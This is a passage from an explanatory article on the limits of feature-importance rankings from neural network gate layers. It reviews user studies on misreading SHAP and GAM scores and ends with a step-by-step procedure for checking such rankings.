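A weight can also be low because a variable hardly moved while the plant was collecting data. If a controller holds a pressure within a narrow band, the network has little chance to learn what a large change would do. Operators still need the pressure gauge to see at once if the controller fails.

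### Causes, correlates and corrections

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists three claims found in published applied papers: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its score, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. It argues that no standard attribution method supports any of them without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose. A gate weight supports the one-unit claim even less than a SHAP score does, because it has no direction or natural unit.

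In the breast tumour rankings of Ellinson and colleagues, INVASE's two top genes have known links to the disease, but those links come from earlier biological research. They make the ranking more plausible, but the ranking supports only the claim that the two genes helped a network make predictions. A laboratory choosing which gene to silence in a tumour would need evidence from an experiment that silenced that gene.

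A highly ranked feature may not even correlate with the outcome. Suppose a neighbour's generator stands beside the kiosk's hatch thermometer, runs on random days and adds four degrees to the reading. A column recording whether the generator is on is, by itself, unrelated to ice cream sales. But a network that relies on the hatch thermometer needs this column to distinguish a true 29-degree day from a 25-degree day with the generator running. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Feature salience* (2026) cites theoretical and experimental evidence that popular attribution methods regularly give importance to suppressors. A gate layer's high weight on the generator column could accurately reflect how the network uses it, but switching the generator off would not increase ice cream sales.

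In credit, people can mistake a ranking for a list of things an applicant should change. Caraker and colleagues describe a hypothetical lender whose model uses income and the ratio of debt payments to income. They suggest that each feature could be the top driver in about half of 20 retrained models, so the reason given in a refusal letter would depend on the random seed. In the loan data they tested, however, none of the correlated pairs was unstable.

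Even a stable ranking would be a poor guide for the applicant. Someone who earns 3,000 euros a month and pays 1,200 towards debts has a debt-to-income ratio of 40%. A raise to 3,600 euros lowers the ratio to 33%, so income and the ratio change together. Neither feature's weight measures the total effect of these changes on the prediction, and therefore on the lender's decision. That effect is also different from the raise's effect on how likely the applicant is to repay.

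In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied what people do when an explanation lacks the information they want. They trained a neural network on six features from real home-equity credit data and presented it as a system for deciding whether to raise a credit card limit. Nine people examined explanations of individual decisions, including SHAP scores. They generally read correctly what an explanation showed, but often filled in what it left out with assumptions. For example, participants treated characteristics of a curve plotting the prediction against one feature as evidence of that feature's importance. Xuan and colleagues also describe how a user might wrongly conclude that an applicant should increase a feature with a negative score. Bilodeau and colleagues found that the sign of a SHAP score doesn't reliably show whether increasing a feature would raise or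 lower the prediction. A gate ranking doesn't include direction at all, so readers have to supply their own.

There seems to be no well-documented case of a hospital, lender or government making a harmful decision because it misread a gate ranking, so nobody knows how often this happens. The better evidence comes from studies of people using other kinds of importance scores.

### What users do with importance scores

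In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists work with census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, and five used SHAP on a tree model. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age.

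Four of the 11 participants noticed something odd about age. One of the others dismissed the spike, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The data also recorded education twice, under two names, which can split its importance between the two columns and make each look minor. Only three participants noticed this, although the researchers counted any mention of confusion or suspicion as noticing. On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7.

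A survey of 197 data scientists followed. Some saw the real plots, and others saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared at the top. The rearrangement lowered participants' confidence in the model but did not significantly change how ready they thought it was for use. About two thirds of all participants gave it a high rating. Some of them may have relied on the model's accuracy of about 90% rather than trusting the ranking. Only 1.9% of participants accurately described what the score axis of the overall importance plot represented, and 48% did not understand it at all.

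Kaur, Conrad and colleagues later measured how such plots affect people's answers (*Interpretability Gone Bad*, 2024). They divided 119 machine learning practitioners into five groups and asked them five multiple-choice questions about a similar model. One question was which feature the practitioners would remove if they had to remove one, a decision much like the one at the gas plant.

| What the group had | Correct answers | Average time in minutes |
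|---|---|---|
| No built-in explanation tool | 59% | 19.7 |
| GAM plots | 44% | 3.9 |
| SHAP plots | 42% | 4.6 |
| Interactive dashboard with a GAM | 41% | 3.3 |
| Interactive dashboard with SHAP | 42% | 4.6 |

The groups with tools answered nearly one fewer of the five questions correctly than the group without them, and took about a quarter of the time or less. Kaur and colleagues conclude that people settled for answers that looked good enough in the plots. The group without tools had code for printing overall feature importances, so the study didn't compare people with a ranking to people without one. The results suggest that people understood the model better when they had to do more of the analysis themselves.

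Exact weights may be no safer than SHAP scores. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested exact weights in four experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression model. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features, but its predictions for the apartments were the same.

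People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were best at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely when that would have helped them. In the first experiment, the last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who saw the coefficients were less likely to correct these mistakes, and this was because the coefficients were displayed, not because the model used fewer features.

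Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted people from the unusual apartments. When they added a note about the odd combination of rooms, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. In an experiment that asked people for their own estimate before showing them the model, those who saw the coefficients also corrected more of the mistakes. Both remedies would be easy to try with a gate ranking.

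*Does Explanation Correctness Matter* (2026) describes the wider evidence on how explanations affect people as mixed. In several studies, explanations made people rely more on a system whether or not it was right, while in others they reduced excessive reliance and improved decisions.

None of these experiments tested a gate layer. The GAM is the nearest comparison, since its importance scores also come from the model itself. In the 2020 survey, people read GAM plots more accurately than SHAP plots, so a short list of gate weights might be easy to read too. But the GAM groups rated the model just as ready for use as the SHAP groups did, and in the 2024 experiment GAM plots did not protect people from wrong answers.

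### How practitioners choose between rankings

A user who checks a gate layer against SHAP scores may get two different feature rankings. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 21 of 25 data scientists said they often encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They typically looked at the top five to ten features, and 18 said they paid close attention to their order, but 24 considered the raw scores of different methods not directly comparable.

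A second study gave 25 people pairs of explanations for a neural network with seven features and asked which one they would rely on. About a third of their reasons were about the method's theory or publication date, and another third were about which explanation better matched their intuition. People who choose by intuition favor plausible explanations, so they would tend to pass over a ranking that exposed a surprising fault in the network.

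The paper's headline figure, 86%, is the share of responses that showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no idea how to resolve a disagreement. It appears to come from the 14 participants who had met such disagreements at work. Seven of them used personal rules, five had no clear method, and two proposed using a measure such as faithfulness. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but nothing in it suggests that practitioners share a good procedure.

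### Four ways to misread a ranking

| Mistake | Example from the kiosk | What the ranking can support |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a correlate for a cause | The tub count ranks first, so adding empty tubs will raise sales. | The network may rely heavily on the tub count. |
| Taking a zero weight for no influence | The wall thermometer has a weight of zero, so temperature doesn't matter. | This network can do without that column. |
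| Taking a rough grouping for an exact order | Price is third and sunshine fourth, so price matters more. | Both belong to the lower group until repeated training separates them. |
| Taking an average for an individual case | Price ranks first for the summer, so it explains the forecast for a day in a heatwave. | Price may matter most over the summer as a whole. |

These mistakes need different remedies. Training a hundred networks would show whether price reliably ranks above sunshine, but all hundred might rank the tub count first even if it doesn't cause sales. Averaging wouldn't help an individual applicant either. If debt ranks first across all of a lender's customers, that can't explain why the lender refused someone who has no debts.

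Offering users more plots may not help either. Xuan and colleagues gave interviewees a dashboard of other explanations and then a chatbot that could select one, but neither reliably corrected misunderstandings. They next built a chatbot that explains why the first explanation does not support the user's conclusion and offers another that answers the user's question. In a test with 316 people, this chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognize unsupported conclusions. A gate ranking should therefore come with a plain statement of what it cannot show.

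### What to check, in order

No study has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step guards against an error described above.

1. State the causal question. "Can we drop this column?" concerns the accuracy of the forecast. "Which faulty sensor could set off an alarm?" concerns input effects. "Which setting should we change to remove more carbon dioxide?" concerns effects on the outcome, and for that question a gate ranking can only suggest what to investigate.

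2. Standardise the inputs, using the averages and standard deviations of the training rows. Make a note of any column that barely varied before standardising, because a low weight on it may reflect the lack of variation.

3. Retrain with several random seeds, keeping the data and settings the same. Caraker and colleagues use five models to look for unstable pairs and recommend at least 25 for averaging. With only five, the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors is too low. If the gaps between two equally important features follow a bell curve, it would separate them about 12% of the time instead of 5%. A threshold of 2.78 corrects this.

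4. Group features that carry the same information. Correlations between pairs can miss such a group. If the gas and amine temperatures vary independently and by the same amount, their difference has a correlation of only about 0.7 with each, in size, although the two together determine it exactly. Predicting each column from all the others will reveal this.

5. Measure input effects on the same networks that supplied the gate weights. Change one input in each row, record the absolute change in the output, and average over the rows. Then change each group together, in combinations that could really occur. To explain a single case, make the changes in that row only.

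6. Report the agreement at the head of the list. Since users mostly look at the first five to ten features, give the overlap there and say how often the feature with the largest input effect also had the largest gate weight. Show features as tied if the training runs can't separate them.

7. Call a feature a cause of the outcome only if there is causal evidence from outside the network, such as an experiment or a well-supported adjustment for common causes. At the gas plant, the operators could raise the reboiler temperature within safe limits on randomly chosen days and compare the carbon dioxide left in the gas with the level on the other days.
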